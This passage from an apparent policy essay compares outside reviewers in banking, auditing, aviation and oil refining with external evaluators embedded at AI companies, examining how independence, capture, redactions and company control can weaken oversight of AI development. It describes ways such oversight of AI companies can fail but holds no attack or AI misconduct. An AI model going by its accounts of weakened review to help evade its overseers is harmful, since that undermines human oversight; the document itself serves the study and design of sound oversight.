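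A company can properly object to a draft, since reviewers make mistakes and the company often knows the facts better. But the company should have to show that the draft is wrong, and the partner mentioned no error in the email. The email is unusually good evidence because the reviewer gave the motive in writing, whereas the researchers who studied car testers and factory auditors had to infer leniency from patterns in thousands of results.

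Deloitte paid $10 million and agreed to take no new consulting work from banks regulated by New York for a year. Better Markets' *Deloitte Pays New York $10 Million Penalty, Halts Service* (2013) quotes a report that the state had never punished a consulting firm this way before. The punishment applied only to the advisory arm and came about eight years after the work. A partner deciding in 2005 whether to please the bank would have had little reason to expect it. In the incentive model's terms, the chance of being caught was low, and discovery seems to have depended on somebody reading old emails.

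The agreement also required Deloitte, whenever a bank hired it under a deal with the New York regulator, to disclose all its work for the bank in the previous three years, meet the regulator every month, and keep a record of recommendations the bank did not adopt. The monthly meetings are probably the most useful requirement, because the regulator can ask what the consultant is finding before the bank has had a chance to argue about the wording. The record of rejected recommendations would reveal a case like this one only if it included those the consultant removed from a draft.

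This kind of editing is also a risk for AI evaluators, and the safeguards they have negotiated do little to prevent it. Marking redactions, as the METR and Redwood investigators mostly did at OpenAI, shows readers where the company cut something, but not whether a reviewer dropped a finding after a difficult conversation. Findings would be harder to drop quietly if reviewers sent each draft to a board committee or a government body at the same time as they sent it to the company.

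### Facebook and PwC

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered Facebook to have an outsider assess its privacy practices every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. The commission was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but the Daily Herald reports that its leaders recognised the potential for conflicts of interest. William Kovacic, a former commissioner, told the newspaper that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

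In April 2017 PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked well enough over the previous two years to give "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. The public learned of the report a year later, when the privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. By then, it was public knowledge that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested the personal data of up to 87 million Facebook users.

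EPIC's *FOIA Cases* dates the harvesting to between 2014 and 2016, which overlaps with the period PwC assessed, February 2015 to February 2017. Facebook had known about the misuse since 2015. According to 9to5Mac, it was unclear whether Facebook told PwC about it or was required to.

The wording of PwC's opinion helps explain how it could be so favourable. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes the opinion, which PwC based on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", Facebook's own written account of its controls. An accountant who works this way takes the list of controls from the company and tests whether they operate as described.

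A company can pass such a test and still have a serious problem. For example, it might state that staff check every new app before letting it collect users' data. An assessor could confirm this without ever asking what the developers do with the data afterwards. The opinion would be accurate, but its conclusion that the company's privacy controls were effective would mislead the public.

That is only a partial defence of PwC. An opinion that gives "reasonable assurance" allows for small lapses, but this transfer affected tens of millions of people. PwC's favourable opinion is much harder to excuse if Facebook told it about the transfer. If Facebook didn't, PwC was relying on a company that had reason to withhold bad news.

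PwC reached the opposite conclusion in its next assessment. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that in June 2019 the firm told Facebook it could not complete its work, but that if it had, it would have found the controls not effective enough. The company, the assessor and the 2012 order had not changed, but by then privacy groups had criticized PwC over its 2017 report, and the commission was investigating whether Facebook had broken the order.

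PwC may have become stricter because other people were now looking at the same facts. The auditors in Gujarat also became more accurate after a surprise check on one of their clients. But PwC may instead have known more in 2019, used a different test, or found that the controls had got worse. One pair of reports is not enough to tell these explanations apart. The second report was of little use as a warning because it reached Facebook more than a year after the scandal broke.

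AI companies also write accounts of their own safeguards and ask outsiders to assess them. An evaluator who has only such an account to work from, like METR's reviewers of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company to disclose, unprompted, every relevant incident it knows about. The evaluator should also be free to say that the company's list of safeguards is missing something, because an opinion on whether the listed safeguards work would not reveal the omission.

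### Boeing's three settlements

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, about part of the plane's flight control system. In January 2021 the company settled a charge of conspiring to defraud the government. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and to improve its controls against fraud over the next three years.

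The settlement did not include a monitor; Boeing would report on its own progress instead. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* explains that the misconduct was not widespread, involved few employees and had no help from senior management. It adds that other Boeing staff had told different FAA officials about the change to the system, and that the company had already made improvements.

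John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, called the finding that the misconduct was limited "without precedent" in an interview for Corporate Crime Reporter's *Columbia Law Professor John Coffee Says Boeing Deferred Prosecution Agreement One of the Worst*. He argued that prosecutors could not know this, because they usually rely on an independent law firm to investigate and he saw no sign of one here. Another reason for caution is that the agreement records that Boeing did not cooperate for the first six months and that its response frustrated the investigation.

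In January 2024, as the three years were ending, a door panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) gives the reasons for that decision. In the department's view, which the document does not present as an admission by Boeing, the company had strengthened its compliance office but had not extended its anti-fraud controls to manufacturing and quality.

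One of the department's examples concerns work done out of order. Boeing assembles aircraft in a set sequence, and a step that workers miss is harder to complete later and more likely to cause defects. Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing found in its own safety assessments that out-of-order work could lead it to deliver an unsafe aircraft, but senior executives still prioritized keeping planes moving through the factory. The compliance office took no part in those assessments, so it never considered whether the problem might lead to false records or false statements to the FAA.

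A monitor might have noticed that the compliance office was missing from these assessments, and could have told the government long before the three years were up. But this is far from certain, because the original offence concerned what two pilots told a regulator, and a monitor who kept strictly to that subject might never have visited a factory. The case is stronger evidence against letting a company report on itself than for the claim that a monitor would have prevented the breach.

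#### From monitor to consultant

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept three years of probation with a monitor. The government would choose the monitor from six candidates, and Boeing could reject one. Haugh and Chen thought this was better than the usual procedure because the government would advertise publicly for candidates. Relatives of some of the victims instead wanted the court to choose the monitor and receive the reports, because the government had already been overseeing Boeing for years without success.

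The judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal in December 2024. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2024), he gives two reasons, both about the monitor. The first was a clause requiring the government to follow its diversity and inclusion policy when choosing the monitor. The government insisted it would choose on merit alone, but O'Connor did not believe that race would play no part. The second was that the deal gave the court too small a role, because the monitor would report to the government and the court could not require Boeing to follow the monitor's advice on fraud as a condition of probation.

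O'Connor wanted a more independent monitor, but Boeing ended up without one. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department agreed to drop the charge. Boeing would pay another $243.6 million in penalties and $444.5 million to the victims' families, spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, and hire an "independent compliance consultant" for two years.

| | 2021 settlement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
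|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewer | None | Monitor | Compliance consultant |
| Who chooses | Nobody | Government, though Boeing may strike out one of six candidates | Boeing proposes, department approves |
| Who reports to the department | Boeing | Monitor | Boeing and the consultant |
| Must Boeing follow the advice? | No reviewer to give any | Not as a condition of probation | No, but it must give reasons for refusing |

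The consultant's terms are stronger than the title suggests. The consultant must tell the department directly about any apparent crime, and about any information that Boeing withholds without good reason. Boeing cannot discuss a job with the consultant during the assignment, or employ the consultant for two years afterwards. These terms are better than much of what AI companies have agreed with their evaluators. However, the consultant's reports will normally stay secret, and much of the work is watching Boeing test itself.

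The consultant also cannot review the substance of Boeing's design, engineering or manufacturing decisions, because those belong to the FAA. This division of labour is sensible when a specialist regulator exists and does its job. But it leaves a gap, since the department complained that Boeing had kept its controls against fraud apart from its factories. The consultant can check that Boeing has a procedure for keeping honest records of a repair, but not whether the repair was sound. If an AI company limited its reviewer similarly, no equivalent of the FAA would examine the technical decisions.

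In November 2025 O'Connor granted the government's request to dismiss the charge. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he noted that the government had once insisted that Boeing could not reform without a monitor, but now trusted it to do so with "a consultant of its own choosing". He agreed with the families that this would not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. But he concluded that the law did not let him refuse a dismissal that prosecutors had requested in good faith merely because he thought it unwise.

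The government replied that Boeing had made real progress and that the FAA had tightened its oversight since January 2024. It also argued that a trial would have been risky, which O'Connor called "unserious" because Boeing had already signed a confession. The families went to the regional federal appeals court, which denied their request in March 2026 and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, refused to rehear the case in May. As with HSBC, the courts had very little power over a settlement that prosecutors and the company both wanted. A reviewer whose position depends on prosecutors can therefore lose it when prosecutors change their policy, even if the company hasn't changed.

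### How cases like these become public

All four cases are well documented because something had gone wrong. Members of Congress asked the GAO to examine the foreclosure review. A New York regulator cited the Deloitte email while investigating Standard Chartered. EPIC asked for PwC's report after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and the Boeing papers exist because two planes crashed. A reviewer who found a problem early and persuaded the company to fix it would have left few public traces, since monitors' reports are usually secret and the company would not want to publicize the problem.

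This can greatly distort our view of how often reviews fail. Suppose 90 of 100 reviews go well and 10 go badly, and one in 50 of the good ones becomes public, compared with half of the bad ones. We would then hear about five bad reviews and about two good ones, and might conclude that most reviews fail.

Cases are still useful for showing how a review can fail, which helps in writing better terms of engagement. They are a poor guide to how often reviews fail, and could make failure seem either more or less common than it is. Deloitte's deleted recommendation stayed hidden for about seven years, until a regulator with the power to demand emails investigated the bank. Other consultants may have made similar deletions at banks that nobody investigated.

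## Evidence from examiners stationed inside banks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, citing a precedent from banking, where regulators sometimes station "supervisors" alongside a bank's own staff. These resident examiners have worked inside the largest American banks for decades. Studies give good reason to think that bank examination makes banks more careful, but they do not show that examiners have to work inside the bank. Every examiner they cover could also draw on the government's powers.

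### What a resident examiner is

A resident examiner is a public employee who works full time at one large bank. Most smaller banks get a visit every 12 to 18 months. The main federal agencies that employ examiners are the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records and question its staff, and obstructing them can be a crime. The bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them.

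Examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market prices. A poor rating can stop a bank from buying a rival or raise the price of its deposit insurance. Examiners also send the bank formal warnings that list problems it must fix.

If a bank ignores the warnings, the agency can force it to act. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar who heads the University of Wyoming's law school, says in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, that regulators can limit a bank's growth, order it to end a line of business, force changes in management and, in extreme cases, close it. The AI evaluators Amodei proposed could only investigate and report.

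Banks pay for much of this supervision through fees, and they cannot withhold a fee because of a harsh report. But some could change regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a smaller agency funded by fees from the firms it supervised. An agency that loses fees when a bank leaves can have a financial reason to be lenient, even if none of its examiners has one. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision after the financial crisis.

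### What happened when the examiners left

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied a rare case in which supervision of thrifts nearly disappeared while the rules stayed the same. Thrifts, or savings and loan associations, took deposits and lent mainly for housing. In 1983 the office that supervised thrifts in Texas and several neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisors quit rather than go.

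Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left. Only two field agents remained to monitor almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. If each thrift took one agent a week, the two would have needed nearly five years to cover them all.

The thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, which absorbs losses poorly. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent thrifts. In 1986, the national regulator brought in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks, according to Kandrac and Schlusche's slides on the study. They write in their 2017 working paper that the extra risk-taking then stopped.

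This is strong evidence that supervision itself made the difference, because the examiners left over a relocation and not because of anything the thrifts had done. Thrifts in other districts faced identical rules and did not behave this way. In a 2018 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche also report that otherwise similar institutions with a different supervisor showed none of these patterns. That counts against the obvious alternative explanation, the regional economy, which depended on oil and was exposed to the 1986 collapse in oil prices.

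Thrift owners had an unusual temptation to gamble. Deposit insurance gave savers little reason to leave a reckless thrift, and the owner of a nearly bankrupt one could keep any winnings while the insurer covered the losses. An AI company that fears falling behind its rivals may also be tempted to take risks that other people would bear, but we can't assume it would respond to a reviewer as strongly as the thrifts did.

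### Banks that get more attention

Losing almost all supervision is an extreme case, and the more common question is whether extra supervision makes a difference to a bank that already has some. As with monitors, simply comparing banks that get more supervision with those that get less would mislead, because examiners spend more time on troubled banks.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this by using records of how supervisors spent their time. The Fed divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors give the largest banks in each district more attention than the banks' size, complexity and risk would explain. A bank with $20 billion in assets might be the largest in one district and only the tenth largest in another. The researchers matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts, and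 compared their performance.

The banks that got more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. In a summary of an earlier version of the paper, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) report that these banks' shares were less risky but returned correspondingly less. Shareholders may therefore have accepted lower returns for the added safety, even though the banks' profits were no lower.

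The match is imperfect because attention from local politicians and newspapers may make the largest bank in a region cautious, whatever the examiners do. The result still counts against the assumption that close review must hold a company back. It also contrasts with Gallo and colleagues' weaker evidence that patents fell after corporate monitorships, though we can learn little about frontier AI research from bank lending.

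Neither of these bank studies compares resident examiners with visiting ones. The thrift examiners travelled from place to place, and Hirtle and colleagues measured how much time supervisors spent on a bank, not where they worked. The studies are good evidence for having enough examiners with real powers, but no evidence that those examiners need to be stationed inside the bank.

### Two sets of examiners at the same bank

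More examination helps only if examiners are willing to report what they find, and some are more willing than others. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used an American rule under which federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks. Both teams apply the same rules and rating scale, and the timetable is set in advance, so a bank cannot arrange for the more lenient team to come in a bad year.

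Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then reversed some of these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans, more capital and lower profits under federal examiners, which suggests they adjusted their accounts, their conduct or both to suit the examiner.

Ratings are judgements, so the disagreement alone can't show whether state examiners were too lenient or federal ones too harsh. Leniency is the more likely explanation, because where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they received in the financial crisis. However, weak local economies could have contributed to both outcomes.

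The researchers found no support for the theory that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. The gap had more to do with how much weight each regulator gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, with resources. A state regulator may, without any corrupt motive, hesitate to make a local bank cut its lending in a recession. AI evaluators might likewise go easy on a company because they share its hopes for the technology or think its rivals are worse, and rules about fees and future jobs would not prevent that.

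### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest American banks. After the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its examiners had not done more to prevent it. Beim's 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* found the New York Fed too deferential to banks and too keen on internal agreement. Examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, and their findings were weakened as they passed through layers of people who all had to agree. One employee told Beim they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks on the job.

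Beim relied on interviews, so he could show what employees thought was wrong but not how many bad loans a bolder staff would have caught. His findings are credible partly because he was an outsider with wide access and the people he criticised had asked for the criticism. However, the New York Fed did not intend to publish the report, and the public saw it only because a commission investigating the crisis released it.

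The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined in late 2011 and was stationed at Goldman Sachs, the investment bank. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, but her superiors disagreed. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made parts of the recordings public.

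One recorded discussion was about a deal in which Goldman took a fee to hold some shares for Santander, a Spanish bank. The senior Fed official at Goldman thought the deal was legal but shady. But a colleague worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information in future, and suggested reassuring the bank that the examiners were curious and did not mean to criticize. These examiners had a legal right to the information and still behaved as if they depended on Goldman's goodwill. METR's researchers described a similar pressure at OpenAI, where they had no such right.

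The New York Fed rejected allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra purely for poor performance. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit because the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, which left the factual dispute unsettled. Segarra had a grievance, and the broadcasts used only a small part of her recordings, so we cannot tell from them how typical these meetings were. But the recordings were made at the time, and they match what Beim had heard from other employees. In November 2014, shortly before a Senate hearing on the subject, the Fed's board announced a review of whether examiners' dissenting views reached the people who made decisions.

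### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners can report a problem without getting it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The following month Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of how the Fed had overseen the bank.

The examiners had found some of the bank's problems before it failed. In late 2021 they sent it six findings about its liquidity, or its ability to pay depositors on demand. In August 2022 they lowered their rating of its management and began preparing a formal agreement that would commit it to reforms, but they had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The examiners had been slower to recognize how much the bank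 stood to lose from rising interest rates. When the bank's own model showed in 2022 that it was breaching a limit on that risk, the bank changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

The Fed's supervisors could have acted sooner without the bank's permission. In his review, Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but he also described supervisors who kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus when they should have been forcing a remedy. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Barr attributed part of this to a change of policy under his predecessor. That claim calls for some caution because the Fed was reviewing itself and the two men disagreed about regulation. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Fed's board, called for an independent review.

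Two other agencies have since moved further in that direction. New standards at the OCC and FDIC direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from faults in process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, defended the change as a way to focus oversight, not weaken it, in Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap the limits because of the risks AI poses to banks, as Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports.

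Examiners can waste a bank's time on paperwork, but many of the early warnings at Silicon Valley Bank were about process, such as how the bank tested its ability to survive a run. Process may matter even more at an AI company, because a reviewer who waits for material harm could be too late.

### Publishing enforcement actions

Publicity can make a hesitant regulator act. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, studied a 1989 law that required American bank regulators to publish their formal orders against banks. Ratings and examination reports stayed secret, so the public could see what formal action regulators took but not everything they knew about a bank.

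After the change, regulators issued more orders and intervened sooner. They intervened sooner still in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that they cared how they would look. Uninsured deposits fell at banks that received an order, and troubled banks failed faster, even though their capital and loans improved.

The law came in the middle of the thrift crisis and changed much else about regulation. Kleymenova and Tomy tested whether these factors explained their results, and the results held up. Hirtle and Kovner, in a survey of research on bank supervision, still warn that the effects of disclosure are hard to separate from those of other changes in supervision and regulation.

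Publication also had drawbacks. Regulators began to rely more on signs of trouble that the public could already see, and they used more standard wording in their orders. An evaluator who publishes everything could likewise start to favour safe topics and cautious wording.

### The trade-off between closeness and objectivity

Like the returning factory auditors, an examiner who stays at a bank may grow friendly with its managers, and needs their help again the next day. But the examiner also hears about problems early. Nobody has measured how many problems visiting and resident examiners notice or report, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a visiting examiner notices 30 of every 100 serious problems and reports 90% of those, while a resident notices 60 and reports 60%. The visitor would report 27 problems and the resident 36. If familiarity cut the resident's reporting rate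 to 40%, the resident would report only 24, and the bank would be better off with the visitor.

Bank regulators rotate examiners, among other methods, to keep the benefits of closeness while limiting its drawbacks. The OCC, for example, moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. American law also bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the agency, from taking a job at a bank they have examined. But when examiners rotate, some knowledge of the bank is lost. Silicon Valley Bank got a new team of examiners in 2021, when it grew into the Fed's programme for larger banks, and that team did not issue its first ratings until August 2022.

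A second team can check the resident examiners' work without replacing them. Since 2010 a committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve has overseen supervision of the largest banks, so the people who see a bank every day no longer make the main decisions about it alone. Specialists also examine one subject at several banks at once, which makes it easier to notice when a resident team has grown used to something that would alarm outsiders. Alternating state and federal examiners provide a similar check at smaller banks. Agarwal and colleagues could detect leniency only because another team examined the same bank.

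Outside review of examiners usually comes late. When a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, the inspector general of the bank's regulator must investigate how the regulator supervised it. This helps regulators supervise the next bank, but an AI evaluator's mistakes might not leave such an obvious failure to investigate. Beim's review is a better model in this respect, because an outsider could interview an evaluator's staff every year or two without waiting for a failure.

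Reviewers can also become close to company staff without being embedded with them. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Rotating reviewers within such a small circle would reduce closeness less than rotation does at an agency with thousands of examiners.

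### How the AI arrangements compare

Anthropic's evaluators resemble resident examiners mainly in where they work and what they can see, and they mostly lack examiners' powers and protections. METR has access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

| Feature | Resident bank examiner | Embedded evaluator at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
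| Continuing access to staff and systems | Yes, by law | Yes, by the company's agreement |
| Who chooses the reviewer | A public agency | The company |
| Can the company end the work? | No | Yes |
| Funding | Public agency, often through compulsory fees | No settled system |
| Common standards | Shared rating scale and manuals | None yet |
| Power to order changes | Yes, through the agency | No |
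| Who gets the full findings | The agency and the bank | Depends on the agreement |
| What the public sees | Formal orders, but not ratings or reports | Published conclusions, with redactions |
| Second team | Common | Not required |

The AI evaluators can publish their findings and bank examiners cannot, but this advantage is limited. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could tell readers so and share its main conclusions freely. Secrecy does less harm in banking because an official with the power to act can read the whole report.

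Hill thinks evaluators will look much like an internal compliance department if the AI company picks them, controls what they see and is free to ignore them. That is a little too harsh on evaluators who can publish. Albert Ziegler, who leads a team that tests unreleased models at the security company XBOW, accepts that evaluators have no veto but argues that they can record a risk the developer overlooked and force it to make an informed decision before release. This is a real benefit, but informing managers does not ensure that they act. Silicon Valley Bank's managers were also well informed, and the bank still had 31 open findings.

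A law could supply some of the missing powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for AI legislation. A law that required companies to admit evaluators but let the companies choose them would copy the least important part of bank examination. Compulsory review could also favour the largest companies. Hill points out that constant supervision is expensive and that big banks can absorb the cost more easily than small ones. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Few of Anthropic's smaller rivals could match that.

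## How accident investigations in aviation and oil refining secure independence

Unlike bank examiners, accident investigators arrive after something has failed. They usually need help from the company involved because its engineers know the equipment best. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes, lets manufacturers and airlines help gather the facts but keeps them out of the analysis. BP, the British oil company, chose and paid for the panel that reviewed its American refineries after an explosion in 2005, yet the panel criticized BP's chief executive by name.

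### How the NTSB investigates a crash

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1974. *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (Elias, 2006) explains that the board may have to criticize the department's rules and oversight, and the public might not trust it to do that from inside the department. The president nominates the five board members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three can belong to the same political party, and at least three must have expertise in transport safety.

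The investigation of a major crash goes roughly as follows, according to guidance from the NTSB (2024) and NTSB's *The Party System*.

1. A team of NTSB staff goes to the scene with one of the board members. Federal law lets the agency inspect wreckage, examine records and compel testimony, so it does not need the company's permission.
2. The NTSB invites organisations with useful technical knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to join as "parties". The aviation regulator, the FAA, takes part automatically, but nobody else has a right to.
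3. The parties' experts work in groups under NTSB direction. The head of each group writes a factual report, and the parties check it for accuracy.
4. The NTSB puts the factual reports in a public file called the docket. It may also hold a public hearing, at which witnesses testify under oath.
5. NTSB staff analyse the facts and draft the final report without the parties. A party can submit its own view of the cause, but that goes in the docket too.
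6. The five board members debate the draft in public and vote on the probable cause and the recommendations. The parties cannot speak to them during the meeting.

The parties may send only technical staff. The regulation reproduced by FindLaw excludes lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers, and it allows a party to be removed for withholding information. Removal is a serious threat because a manufacturer would no longer learn firsthand what the investigators were finding.

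### Manufacturers inside the investigation

The NTSB has about 400 employees and handles about 2,000 aviation cases a year, plus 500 involving railways, roads, ships and pipelines. It could not keep a specialist on every part of every aircraft, so manufacturers help with its investigations. But a manufacturer whose part failed may face enormous lawsuits, and Salon (1999) pointed out that this meant the people with the most to lose were helping to determine the cause.

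Defenders of the system replied that everyone involved has a conflict of interest. An airline would rather blame the aircraft and the manufacturer would rather blame the pilots, so each has a reason to expose the other's selective use of evidence. This argument is good when the parties' interests are opposed but weaker when they coincide, as they might if a fault lay in a design the FAA had approved.

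Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, asked the research organisation RAND to review the system after several difficult investigations, including that of TWA flight 800, which exploded off Long Island in 1996. RAND's report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the system works well in most circumstances, but that the parties' conflicts of interest could damage an investigation or appear to do so. It recommended that the NTSB make more use of experts from government laboratories and universities.

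The NTSB kept the party system and still addresses the problem by separating fact-finding from analysis. This helps, but whoever supplies the facts can influence the analysis. An investigator who relies on a manufacturer for test data may not know which other tests to ask about. Parties can also lobby the board members after the fact-finding ends.

American Airlines and Airbus, which made the plane, both lobbied the NTSB after American's flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001, according to the agency's former chairman Ellen Engleman Conners. She said lobbying had delayed the agency's work but had never changed a result. However, Elias notes that the board, with two members dissenting, reordered the causes its staff had recommended, putting more emphasis on the design of the rudder controls and less on American's pilot training.

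The majority may have had an innocent reason, since the new order better matched the report's new recommendations, which concerned the rudder. The vote alone doesn't show whether lobbying had an effect. But the public could see that the board had overruled its staff and could read the dissent.

### Tracking the recommendations

The NTSB sends recommendations to regulators, companies and others, but cannot order anyone to carry them out. It then judges whether each response is acceptable. Elias reports that by 2006 the board had made more than 12,000 recommendations, and about 83% had led to improvements that it accepted.

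That figure is high for an agency with no power to enforce its advice, but it is 20 years old and does not show how long the changes took. An agency can also raise the figure by asking for less. Critics raised a similar worry when the NTSB began working more closely with transport regulators to draft recommendations. Consultation might make the advice more practical, or it might lead the NTSB to drop whatever the regulator would find difficult.

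A regulator may also have a good reason to refuse. The NTSB wanted airlines to require child seats for children under two. The FAA replied that some families would then have to buy an extra ticket and might drive instead, which is arguably more dangerous than flying.

More recently, the FAA refused to require equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. The Air Current reports that the FAA agreed the equipment was useful but preferred to encourage airlines to adopt it voluntarily. In 2022 the NTSB replied that this was not enough. Almost a year and a half later, the FAA answered that it would not require anything more, and it repeated this in 2024. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines flight collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

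NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) reports that the agency's investigation of that collision produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Congress then left for its August 2026 recess without passing a final bill on the subject, and the NTSB was still urging it to act. Tracking recommendations created a record of what the FAA had refused to do and why, though it did not force the regulator to change its mind before the collision. AI companies could similarly be asked to publish a dated answer to every recommendation, which would take little effort, and the reviewer would then mark each answer as acceptable or not.

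### The panel that BP appointed

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Two other serious incidents followed there that summer. In August the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies, urged BP to set up an independent panel on safety at its five American refineries.

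BP's chief executive, John Browne, appointed the 11 members, and BP paid for everything. James Baker, a former secretary of state, was the chairman. The others included a trade union's safety expert, a professor of engineering at MIT, a former member of the Chemical Safety Board and retired managers from other companies.

The panel's charter, which appears in the 2007 report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, limited BP's power after that. Only a majority of the panel could remove a member, and only for good cause. BP could point out factual errors in the report but could not change the text, and the report had to go to the Chemical Safety Board, BP's workforce and the public.

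The charter also required the panel to examine how BP's managers oversaw safety and what the company's safety culture was like, and barred it from assigning blame or looking for the root causes of the explosion. The panel concentrated on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks, rather than on accidents such as falls.

The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and reviewed over 340,000 pages of documents, but they could not compel BP to provide anything. BP withheld legally privileged papers, some personnel records and a few documents it considered sensitive, though it described some of these aloud. Nobody fully searched the company's email. The panel believed BP had acted in good faith, but the lack of a full email search is a significant gap, since an email revealed why Deloitte watered down its report on Standard Chartered.

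Outside engineers also spent two weeks at each of four refineries and observed another auditor's work at Texas City. They checked what was happening in the plant as well as what the procedures required. At the refinery in Whiting, Indiana, they found pressure trapped between several rupture disks and the relief valves above them. A rupture disk is a thin seal that should burst when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, and trapped pressure can stop it from bursting in time. Operators had recorded the abnormal readings every quarter for two years. The engineers told the managers immediately, and BP fixed the problem without waiting for the report.

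#### Asking the workforce

In May 2006 the panel surveyed employees and contractors at all five refineries, and 7,451 of 10,298 (72%) responded. The panel asked whether they agreed with each of 65 statements, including one that workers did not bother to report minor incidents. The survey was anonymous, and the panel promised not to publish results for any group of fewer than 15 people.

No other company had used the same questionnaire, so the panel could not say whether BP was worse than its competitors. The panel also treated the answers as perceptions, not facts. It thought a statement deserved managers' attention if about 20% of people gave a worrying answer, even though that result would look good in an ordinary staff survey.

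Even a response rate of 72% leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 20% of those who responded gave a worrying answer, the true share of the workforce could be from 14% to 42%, depending on how the others would have answered. But the survey reached far more people than interviews could, and a manager could not easily dismiss it as the complaints of a few unhappy workers.

### Why the report was not a whitewash

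In January 2007, the panel reported material deficiencies in process safety at all five refineries, not just Texas City. BP had seen injury rates fall and wrongly concluded that it was also controlling the risk of explosions. The panel also criticized Browne, who had appointed it. MarketWatch (2007) quotes the panel's view that safety would probably have been better if he had shown as much leadership on it as he had on the environment.

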